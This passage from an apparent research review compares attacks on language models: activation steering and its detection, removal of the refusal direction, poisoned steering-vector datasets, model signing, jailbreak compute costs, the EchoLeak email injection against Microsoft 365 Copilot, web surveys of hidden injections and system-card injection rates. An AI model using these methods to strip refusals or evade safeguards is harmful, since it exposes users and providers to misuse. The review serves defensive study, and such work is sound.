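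### Vectors that the trained models miss

The training produced a detector for certain directions rather than for disturbances in general. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors by several other methods and scaled them all to the same length. Detection rates were 64% to 96% for vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the kind used in training, at most 9% for vectors with a similarity below 0.3, and 0% for random directions. They acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this gap.

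The result for random directions is partly due to the training, which taught the models to answer "no" when the vector was random. Korznikov and colleagues found that large random vectors can make a model answer harmful requests, so a security detector would have to treat random vectors as attacks too. Nobody knows whether the same training would work as well with that change.

The models were also less reliable when a vector entered early in the network. With the injection point a quarter of the way through the layers, both models tested detected injections poorly, and one version of Gemma reported an injection in every trial without one. Gemma's report was correct only 70% of the time when the system prompt discussed a different concept from the injected one.

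### What models detect without special training

The untrained models in the table hardly ever reported a vector, but they received little explanation of what to look for. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on nine Claude models not trained for the task. In the prompt, Lindsey told each model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it noticed one.

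A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise, the model could have inferred the injection from reading its own answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. None of the production models falsely reported an injection in 100 trials. The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreement.

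Detection depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection. The model also rarely noticed random vectors. These had to be two to four times as long as the most successful concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model noticed 9 out of 100.

These Claude models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a 20% success rate after a careful explanation is too low for a security system to rely on, especially since ordinary users don't begin each conversation by asking about injected thoughts.

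Later experiments suggest that models detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's answers usually denied that anything had happened, but its middle layers contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last few layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. An operator may therefore learn more by examining the model's middle layers than by asking it.

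*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected vector. By default, certain features in the later layers push the model towards answering "no". An injected vector activates other features, which suppress the first group and let the model answer "yes". The ability comes from later training, because the base model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In the OLMo family, the ability appeared only after DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

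Removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. One possible reason is that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts. Adding a single trained bias vector raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms.

An attacker who edits out a model's refusals may therefore make it better at reporting steering, but the model may not be able to report the edit itself. With no vector present, the edited model claimed to detect something in only 7.3% of trials, although it was asked about injected thoughts, not changes to its weights.

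Models are better at detecting an injected concept than at identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports nearly 88,000 trials in which large Qwen and Llama models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. This is a minor weakness for a defender, because detection is useful even if the model can't identify what was injected.

### Detection without resistance

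In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiment, all five models tested on factual questions became easier to steer towards a chosen wrong answer after they were trained to detect steering. This is partly because strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, and incoherent answers didn't count as the chosen answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent under the same steering, but they often gave the wrong answer that the attacker wanted.

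The training also weakened safety. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. Under the strongest steering, it complied with 19% before and 55% after. Much of this gap was present without steering, but steering also had a larger effect after the training, raising compliance by 32 percentage points instead of 18.

Some models also lost general ability. Gemma 2 9B's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models lost less. Applying only part of the weight change recovered some of the lost ability, but no setting preserved both detection and mathematics. With 90% of the change applied, Gemma still detected every vector, but its mathematics score was 33.2%. With 70% applied, its mathematics score recovered to 66.5%, but its detection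 rate fell to 77%.

A provider would be unwise to train its main model this way. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest training models to answer correctly despite steering, rather than only training them to report it. They leave open whether one model could do both well.

Some evidence suggests that models can resist steering without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards subjects unrelated to the question, such as body positions during a question about probability. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. This happened in 3.8% of responses, or 14.8% when the prompt told the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. The rate for the four smaller models was below 1% without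 that instruction.

A user could see these corrections, since the model never restarted its answer in 7,892 trials without steering. They seem to be mainly a reaction to text the model has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did. The mechanism is therefore less promising against attacks on refusals, because a harmful answer to a harmful request is on topic and may not prompt a correction.

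### Signing and checking model files

Changes to stored weights are easier to detect if someone checks the publisher's signature. *Sentry* (2025) describes signing as a promising defence against software supply chain attacks. The company that runs the model is usually in the best position to check. Customers of a hosted model never receive the files, so they have to trust that company.

Publishers have begun to sign models, but fewer recipients check the signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that they must still be checked manually at the point of use. Kliukovkin has proposed an automatic check for KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models. The component that downloads the model would verify it, because in the usual set-up it is the only part of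 the platform that handles every byte as it arrives. Hashing the files during the download adds less than 0.1% to delivery time, whereas hashing them in a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53%.

Even this check happens only once. Another program with access to the same storage could alter the files afterwards, and the platform doesn't repeat the check when only the main program restarts.

The signature also has to cover the right files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that developers often sign only the weights and treat prompt templates and configuration files as ordinary editable code. Signing and verifying the whole package would stop the attack in that paper. But *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current checks focus on the model and not on what runs it, including software libraries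 and hardware drivers, so an intruder could add a steering vector there.

Many people download a quantised copy made by someone else rather than the file that the original developer signed. Quantising stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, which necessarily changes the file's hash. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature shows only who made it, not whether it is faithful to the original.

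An independent party could test this by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantised models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion, mainly because the file format has no place to describe the software environment used.

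It seems that publishers could fix this problem. Liu and Tsai took four collections that disclosed every input except two settings, supplied those settings, and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. When a reconstruction isn't exact, small innocent differences can hide deliberate ones, and their statistical tests missed a targeted edit. They therefore recommend reproducing files exactly rather than searching for suspicious differences.

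### Poisoned steering datasets

Steering vectors are now shared as files too. Hugging Face hosts vectors for popular open models, and llama.cpp, a common program for running models on personal computers, can load them with one command. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight libraries and formats for such vectors in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*. They found no signatures or hash checks, no limit on which layers a vector could change, and no monitoring while the model ran. Their defence, which suppresses abnormal changes to the activations as the model runs, cut the success rate of their test attack by 80%.

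An attacker can also tamper with the texts used to compute the vector, so signatures alone wouldn't solve the problem. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* reports tests on datasets for four harmless purposes, such as making a model answer in Spanish or in lower-case letters. Changing about 4% to 6% of the tokens was enough to produce vectors that also weakened refusals. With these vectors, the two models tested, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, complied with 20% to 55% of harmful requests, which was 19 to 51 percentage points more than with vectors from the original texts.

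A careful user could recompute the vector, read the texts it was computed from and try the vector on harmless prompts without finding a problem. Recomputing it proves only that it came from those texts. Most of the poisoned vectors had almost the same effect on harmless prompts as the clean ones.

A language model that audited the texts flagged 17 of 960 poisoned ones and none of 320 clean ones. The detection rate per text is very low, but a user would be judging a whole dataset of 40 texts. Eleven of the 17 flagged texts were versions of a single sentence, which can appear at most twice in each dataset, so the flagged texts must have come from at least six of the 24 poisoned datasets. Rejecting any dataset with a flagged text would have caught at least a quarter of the poisoned datasets, though an attacker could run the same audit first.

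Examining the vector itself works much better. The clean vectors were almost at right angles to the refusal direction, with cosine similarities between -0.10 and 0.10. For the poisoned vectors, the average similarity to the direction that suppresses refusals ranged from 0.22 to 0.59, so a threshold between these ranges would have separated the two groups well. In one test, an attacker who kept the similarity below 0.10 retained only 3% of the gain in harmful compliance. Users can also subtract the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction. This removed about 82% of the extra harmful compliance on average and hardly affected how well the vector served its advertised purpose. Both methods depend on the defender knowing which direction matters, so they might miss a vector that caused some other kind of harm.

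This attack shares features with both data poisoning and internal manipulation. As in poisoning, the attacker supplies only text, and the victim unknowingly carries out the rest of the attack. But nobody trains a model on that text, and the harm occurs through the activations, as in steering. The attacker needs a copy of the open model to prepare the dataset but doesn't need access to the victim's computer. An internal attack can therefore spread through shared data, which removes one of its main practical limits. Defenders also have more to inspect, since they can check both the texts and the vector before the model runs.

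## What the attacks cost on a common scale

Wang and Shu claim that steering needs less computation than other attacks, but they compared it only with GCG. They measured only running time, and their two sets of timings disagree. Few experiments have measured both prompt attacks and internal attacks in FLOPs, so most of the comparison has to combine results from separate experiments.

### Ten attempts can mean very different amounts of work

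Researchers usually report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, but the computation per attempt varies between attacks. An attempt with a template requires only one answer from the target. When Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG, each attempt also required calculating a gradient and testing 128 candidate suffixes before the target answered. Comparing the two attacks' success rates after ten attempts ignores this difference.

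The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. *Fair ASR* compares TAP, in which a second model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, with best-of-N (BON), which repeatedly tries random changes to a request. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls to the target, and BON on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, BON succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

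Extrapolating from a small number of attempts is risky too. Earlier researchers fitted BON's results with a power law, under which doubling the attempts always has the same proportional effect. Biroli (2026) found in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent drifts as attempts increase. In Biroli's model, the attack's failure rate falls faster and faster at large numbers of attempts, so a power law fitted to a small test would make the target look safer than it is. Success also depends on both the number of altered prompts and the number of answers sampled from each, which a single query count doesn't separate. Biroli mostly added noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, but altering the prompt's characters produced the same pattern.

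### The computation needed for 50% success

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation three prompt attacks needed to succeed on half of the requests in HarmBench. The attacks were GCG, PAIR (in which a second model rewrites the prompt) and a set of eight templates, with one chosen at random for each attempt. Each attack had up to ten attempts per request and stopped at its first success. The totals include the computation used by an 8-billion-parameter judge and are averaged over all 200 requests, including those where the attack failed.

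The targets included Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The last stage, RLVR, is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check. The table gives the average TFLOPs per request when success reached 50%, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before alignment | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
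| Tulu 3 8B, after SFT | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

On the DPO version of Tulu 3, which has had preference training, GCG needed almost 13 times as much computation as the templates. PAIR succeeded more often than the templates after ten attempts but used about twice as much computation to reach a 50% success rate. An attacker who wants as many answers as possible might prefer PAIR, but templates take less computation if half the answers are enough.

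These figures are averages per request. Only about half of the requests had succeeded at that point, so each success took up to twice as much compute, or about 1,040 TFLOPs with GCG and 80 with templates.

Running times show a similar gap. On one L40S graphics processor, templates and PAIR took between half an hour and an hour for 200 requests, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. GCG took three to ten hours, or about one to three minutes per request.

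The ranking held on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, where the DPO version needed 483, 89 and 37 TFLOPs, but the two benchmarks share some requests, so the evidence is only partly independent. Better support comes from *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026), which also measured success against FLOPs, on several model families, and found that prompting methods tended to be more efficient than optimisation methods such as gradient search. Compute can vary even more among prompt attacks. Security Cube's token counts, from 889 to about 444,000 per attack, would correspond to about 14 to 7,100 TFLOPs if every model involved had 8 billion parameters.

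More training didn't always increase the computation that attacks needed. Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after SFT, and the templates' success rate rose from 50% of requests at that stage to 90% by the end of training. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3 4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. PAIR's success after ten attempts fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. They suggest that the safety training used attacks in natural language, which did little to prepare the model for the strings that GCG finds. Within this one model, the computation needed with templates differed about fivefold between requests about harassment and requests about cybercrime.

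### Checking the formulas against the table

Ehghaghi and colleagues calculate the cost of one template attempt as

2 × target's parameters × answer length + 2 × judge's parameters × length of the judge's input

A GCG step adds the search for a better suffix. They count this as 131 passes through the target, with 128 for the candidates and three for the gradient:

131 × 2 × target's parameters × length of request and suffix

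The reported average lengths are 180 to 320 tokens for the answer, 1,800 to 2,200 for the judge's input, and 80 to 120 for the request and suffix. At these lengths, one template attempt on an 8-billion-parameter target should take 32 to 40 TFLOPs, and one GCG step about 200 to 290. But in the table, templates reach 50% success on the unaligned Tulu 3 at 9.2 TFLOPs and GCG does so at 59.3, well below the calculated compute for even one template attempt or one GCG step.

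The lengths are probably in characters, not tokens. The researchers cut the judge's input to 1,000 characters of the request and 1,500 of the answer, which is about 600 tokens of English, plus fixed instructions. Dividing all the lengths by four, a common estimate of characters per token, gives 8 to 10 TFLOPs for a template attempt and 50 to 73 for a GCG step. The table's figures fall within these ranges, so the table is more believable than the stated lengths. The error doesn't affect the ranking.

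The judge is a larger problem for interpreting the table, because it accounts for about 90% of the compute in a template attempt. If an attacker reads the answers instead of using a judge, templates take about a tenth as much compute. GCG's compute falls by only about an eighth, because most of it goes into the search. A GCG step takes six or seven times as much compute as a template attempt when both include the judge, and 50 to 60 times as much when neither does.

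### Larger targets and suffixes from smaller models

The computation needed for 50% success rose 20-fold with GCG but only 2.8-fold with templates between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a model's size protects it strongly against attacks that need a lot of computation, but only slightly against those that need little. The success rates support this conclusion, since templates still worked on 94% of requests to the 7B model.

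However, the figure of 2.8 is too low as a measure of the attacker's own computation, because it includes the judge's. The same judge checked every model's answers, and it accounted for about 99% of the computation in a template attempt on the 0.5B model. This fixed amount hides most of the growth in the target's computation, which is about 14 times as high per token for the 7B model as for the 0.5B model.

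An attacker can avoid searching on a large target by building the suffix on a small model. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this by building suffixes on Qwen2.5 0.5B and trying them on Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a closed model. (They name Tulu 3 8B as the source when they describe the experiment, but Qwen2.5 0.5B throughout the results.) Each search step on the small model takes about a sixteenth of the computation it would take on the target.

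The suffixes succeeded on only 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so using more compute on the small model didn't help. Transfer therefore greatly reduced the compute needed for the attack but limited how often it could succeed. Unlike steering, though, it can be used to attack a closed model.

### Counting calls to the target

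*Fair ASR* makes a good case for counting calls to the target instead of FLOPs. Every attack from outside has to call the target, but only some use a second model or gradients. Providers limit calls and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests, so calls are often the limit on an attacker. Anyone can also count them, even when the model is closed.

Under this measure, the best of 11 attacks was ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task. With a limit of 100 calls to the target model, it succeeded on 98.7% of requests across five models and used 3.9 calls on average, while BON succeeded on 81.3% and used 42.5. But ReNeLLM may call its helper model many times before each call to the target, and BON has no helper. *Fair ASR* therefore records helper calls separately, and none of the attacks that use a helper was efficient in both kinds of call.

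Eight simple templates that present the request as a coding task also did well here, succeeding on an average of 90.7% of requests with at most eight calls and no helper. In a separate test with a different judge, they were much less effective on some newer closed models, succeeding on 33% of requests to GPT-5 and 11% of requests to each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The small amount of computation that templates needed on small open models may therefore be a poor guide to how much an attack on a leading commercial model would need.

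*Fair ASR* acknowledges that a call count leaves out the number of tokens, the price of the service and the time people spend writing templates. The count is still the more practical measure for someone attacking a hosted model, but the owner of a private copy can make unlimited calls and pays for the computation. Call counts are also a poor way to compare prompt attacks with internal ones, because most of an internal attack's computation can happen between calls.

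### Steering and prompt attacks on the same model

*Jailbreaking the Matrix* (Pramanik, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compares internal and prompt attacks directly. For each request, its internal attack, HMNS, switches off the attention heads (parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) that most influence the reply, then adds a random vector that those heads couldn't have produced. The table gives results for HMNS and three prompt attacks on Llama 3.1 70B, with AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

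| Attack | Success | Calls to the target | Internal passes | Reported TFLOPs per success | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 74% | 12.4 | 0 | 0.44 | 5.2 |
| HMNS | 99% | 1.8 | 32 | 0.53 | 6.1 |
| ArrAttack | 93% | 7.4 | 0 | 0.62 | 6.7 |
| Many-shot | 67% | 10.6 | 0 | 0.91 | 8.0 |

HMNS makes about a quarter as many calls as ArrAttack. Including internal passes reduces its reported advantage to about 15%, and AutoDAN uses less computation than either by that measure.

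The absolute figures can't be right. By the standard formula, a 70-billion-parameter model uses 0.14 TFLOPs per token, so 0.53 TFLOPs is enough for fewer than four tokens. The 32 internal passes would take 4.5 TFLOPs even if each covered a single token. Pramanik and colleagues use a formula that gives a somewhat lower figure per token, but it still comes to about 14 TFLOPs for one answer of 128 tokens, the longest they allowed. Their figures also don't grow with model size. They report 0.58 TFLOPs for a 14-billion-parameter model, which should need a fifth as much computation per token as the 70B model.

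The ranking could still be right if the error affects every attack equally. The running times, which don't depend on the formula, put the four attacks in the same order. But there are reasons to doubt that order. AutoDAN made more calls than ArrAttack, so it should have used more compute unless its prompts and answers were much shorter. The averages cover only successful runs, so they leave out the compute AutoDAN used on the quarter of requests where it failed. In an appendix, Pramanik and colleagues also describe HMNS as using more FLOPs than prompt attacks, and report that prompt attacks can do slightly better when the compute budget is small.

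The experiment is therefore good evidence that HMNS needs fewer calls and succeeds more often. It supports, at most, the claim that HMNS uses roughly as much computation as the better prompt attacks. This is far from enough to show that internal attacks generally use less.

HMNS had a clearer lead when the researchers added defences to Llama 2 7B. With each of six defences, its reported FLOPs per success were 34% to 42% lower than ArrAttack's, mainly because ArrAttack then needed 27 to 45 calls. This advantage may not matter much in practice, because an attacker who can alter activations could usually turn the defences off. They run outside the model, for example by paraphrasing a prompt before the model reads it.

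### When a one-off edit pays for itself

HMNS repeats its analysis for every request, so the compute it needs per request doesn't fall as the attacker makes more of them. An attacker who instead removes the refusal direction from the weights does that work once, and each answer then takes no more compute than usual. How many requests it takes before removal uses less total compute than HMNS depends on how carefully the attacker looks for the direction.

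Arditi and colleagues used 256 instructions to compute the direction. For illustration, suppose that the model has 8 billion parameters and each prompt is 50 tokens long. Running all of them through the model takes

2 × 8 billion × 256 × 50 ≈ 205 TFLOPs

At 41 TFLOPs per request, this equals five template attacks on the DPO version of Tulu 3. But the attacker still has to choose among the directions from different layers. Suppose that the model has 32 layers and the attacker tests one direction from each on 100 prompts, with 150 tokens of prompt and answer every time. This adds

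2 × 8 billion × 32 × 100 × 150 = 7,680 TFLOPs

The total is now 7,885 TFLOPs, and the edit uses more compute overall than templates until about 190 requests. The next table shows the same comparison with the other two attacks.

| One-off work | TFLOPs | Break-even with templates | With PAIR | With GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging activations only | 205 | 5 requests | 3 requests | 1 request |
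| Averaging and testing 32 layers | 7,885 | about 190 | about 100 | about 15 |

The GCG column assumes a new search for every request, so it doesn't apply to reusable suffixes.

All these settings are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. An attacker who judged each direction by the first token of the reply would process only about 50 tokens per test, lowering break-even with templates to about 70 requests. Testing several token positions at each layer, as Arditi and colleagues did, would raise it again. If the attacker reads the answers instead of using a judge, templates take so little compute that break-even rises to between 1,500 and 2,100 requests. The comparison also does not account for the requests on which each attack fails.

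None of these amounts is a serious obstacle. A graphics processor that sustains 100 TFLOPs per second would finish the larger one-off job in 79 seconds. Arditi and colleagues estimate that their attack on a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5. That is plausible, since the same illustrative settings with 80 layers require about 170,000 TFLOPs, which would take just under half an hour at that speed. Even poisoning can take little computation for the attacker, since writing 250 documents requires roughly 7,000 TFLOPs. Someone who already has the model would be unlikely to choose between attacks based on computation alone.

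### The cost of getting access

FLOPs don't measure how hard it is to get access to a model's internals. Arditi and colleagues call the need for the weights an "obvious limitation" of their method compared with adversarial suffixes.

For an open model, access is nearly free. The attacker downloads the file and needs enough memory to hold it, which is about 16 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes for 70 billion. For a closed model, it requires a breach or an insider. If this costs *A*, the earlier formula becomes

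cost per use = (*A* + *C*) ÷ *n* + *u*

Suppose renting the processor costs $2 an hour. The 79 seconds of one-off work then cost about 4 cents, and one template attack about a fiftieth of a cent. If breaking in took $10,000 worth of someone's time, the edit would need about 44 million requests to break even with templates. These prices are also only illustrative, and a customer of a hosted model pays the provider's price rather than the cost of computation. But even if *A* were a hundred times smaller, it would still be far larger than *C*.

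An intruder wouldn't choose this attack to save computation, but might have other reasons to choose it. Someone who controls a running service can alter the answers that all its customers receive, while a jailbreak normally affects only the attacker's own conversation.

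## Evidence from deployed systems

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the target and knew that an attack was under way. Outside the laboratory, an attack enters the public record only if somebody notices and reports it. The record is detailed for prompt injection, because the malicious text is often on web pages that anyone can search, but much less detailed for poisoned training data and internal manipulation.

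### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's own emails and documents. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could extract this data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finalised a patch in May, and Aim Labs published the flaw on 11 June under the name EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack combined several steps to get past Microsoft's safeguards, including a classifier meant to catch prompt injections.

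The attack required no account with the victim's company and almost no computation, but finding a working combination of steps took expert effort. Microsoft took about four months to fix the flaw after Aim Labs reported it. Customers were exposed for longer, because the flaw existed before the researchers found it.

EchoLeak is a confirmed vulnerability, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation of it in an assessment dated 14 June 2025 (GCVE, 2025). CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack and rated its technical impact as total.

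### Instructions hidden in web pages

Surveys of the web can find injections that no victim has reported. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang et al., 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Some instructions tried to disrupt AI systems or improve somebody's reputation, while others tried to protect a site's content or detect AI bots. The targeted systems included web crawlers, customer-support agents and systems that screen job applicants. Not all of these instructions are attacks on users, since a site owner can tell AI crawlers to stay away without harming anyone.

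About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the web page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata, and formatting hid many of the others. A human visitor would therefore miss most of them, but a program that reads the page's source would detect them. Most of the instructions followed a few templates, so searching for known wording should find many of them.

Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 controlled tests on 13 models, with the pages in four formats. The models rarely followed the instructions. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Formats that preserved the page's structure lowered the rate, probably because a model could see that an instruction came from a comment or a header. If the tests were evenly divided, each model had only 100 tests per format, so the highest rates may be based on only a few successes.

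In April 2026, Google published a survey of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. Google first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, then had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on the page, and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were false alarms, often from articles explaining prompt injection. A filter that only looked for these phrases would raise the same false alarms.

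The genuine injections were mostly pranks, requests about how to summarise a page, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A few were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but Google judged them unsophisticated. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google ran the same scan on different snapshots of Common Crawl and found that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Because the scan was the same, better detection tools don't explain the increase. However, Google doesn't give the number of malicious pages, and if it was small, a few extra pages could account for the rise. The scan also missed any injection with unusual wording and most social media, which Common Crawl doesn't collect.

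Security companies have reported similar activity. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, announced on 3 March 2026 that it had observed injections in use on live websites and documented 22 techniques, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint published further examples in the same week as Google.

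These findings show that people are trying prompt injection outside the laboratory, and that an attempt takes little more than a line of text on a page the attacker controls. Khodayari et al. and Google counted instructions on pages but didn't measure how often real users' agents obeyed them.

### Injection rates in system cards

Developers estimate how often injections would work in their products by testing models before release, and publish the results in system cards. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both included results from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark contains about 1,800 attacks from public competitions like the one Dziemian and colleagues described. Gray Swan chose attacks that had transferred well between models.

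The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the benchmark's scenarios.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

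Anthropic, not Google, published the figure for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the other developers' models in Anthropic's comparison had figures between 24% and 53%. These models are no longer the newest; Anthropic, for example, introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

The two companies' figures aren't perfectly comparable. Anthropic switched off its defences against prompt injection but left its general misuse classifiers on, whereas OpenAI says it tested Astra with safeguards enabled. Fable 5.1's measured rate is also based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so the true rate could easily be half or twice that. Even so, the improvement on older models is large, with Astra's rate less than a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

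A low success rate per attempt offers less protection when one message can reach many agents. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Five successes in 7,124 runs is about 0.07% per attempt. If every attempt had that chance of success, an email read by 10,000 agents would compromise about seven of them.

The Gray Swan benchmark uses a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models on the same scenarios used in the tests. For web browsing, Anthropic used a separate set of attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7. The next table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The safeguards are probes that check whatever the agent reads for injected instructions. The browsing test also uses a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

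| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
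| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The coding results differ greatly from the 1.0% on the fixed benchmark, mostly because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers some of the requests. It replaces Fable 5.1 when a classifier flags a request as risky cybersecurity work. In both coding tests, every attack that succeeded without the probes was against Opus 4.8. Users interact with the whole product, so the combined figure for both models is the relevant one for them.

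Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so the number of attempts doesn't fully explain the results. With safeguards, 2.05% of the older attacker's attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would produce at least one success in about 98% of scenarios, but they did so in only 45%. An attacker therefore gains more from finding an easy scenario than from repeating attempts on a hard one.

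Anthropic regards these tests as harsher than real conditions because a real attacker can't practise on the exact task and risks detection with every failed attempt. The detection argument is weaker for injections on public websites, where the attacker can leave the text in place and wait for agents to visit.

The tests also provide evidence that attacks can transfer to updated models. Testers had built the browsing attacks on Opus 4.7, and 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded when Anthropic ran them on Fable 5.1 without safeguards. Eight of the 29 succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself, and the rest succeeded against older models that had taken over from it.

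OpenAI has its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. In tests of indirect injection, GPT-Red's success rate fell from 3.77% of queries to 0.21% with Astra. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so this result is weaker evidence of how well Astra resists unfamiliar attacks than the Gray Swan benchmark is.

### Why poisoning is hard to confirm

An investigator can confirm a prompt injection from the injected text and a log of what the agent did. Confirming that someone poisoned a model is harder, because the investigator has to find the planted examples in the training data, establish that someone put them there deliberately, and show that the model would have behaved differently without them. Usually only the developer has the data, and showing the difference in behaviour may require training another model. An outsider who notices that a model responds strangely to a rare phrase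 has reason to suspect poisoning, but the model might have memorised an odd web page.

Developers train models on crawled pages, so the web surveys are relevant to poisoning. Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on 11,700 pages, so people can evidently get text intended for machines onto far more pages than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a gibberish backdoor. These instructions aren't evidence of poisoning, though, because they are written for models that read the page while in use and don't repeatedly pair a trigger with a response, as a backdoor requires.

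Ordinary data cleaning would probably remove many of the instructions. Most came from a few templates, and Anthropic removes duplicates from its training data and filters it with classifiers. A deliberate poisoner could avoid duplication by varying the text.

Developers publish much less about poisoned training data than about prompt injection. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 has separate results for prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing, but no section on data poisoning. Outsiders can therefore track resistance to prompt injection from one Claude model to the next, but not resistance to poisoning.

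### Edited models and stolen weights

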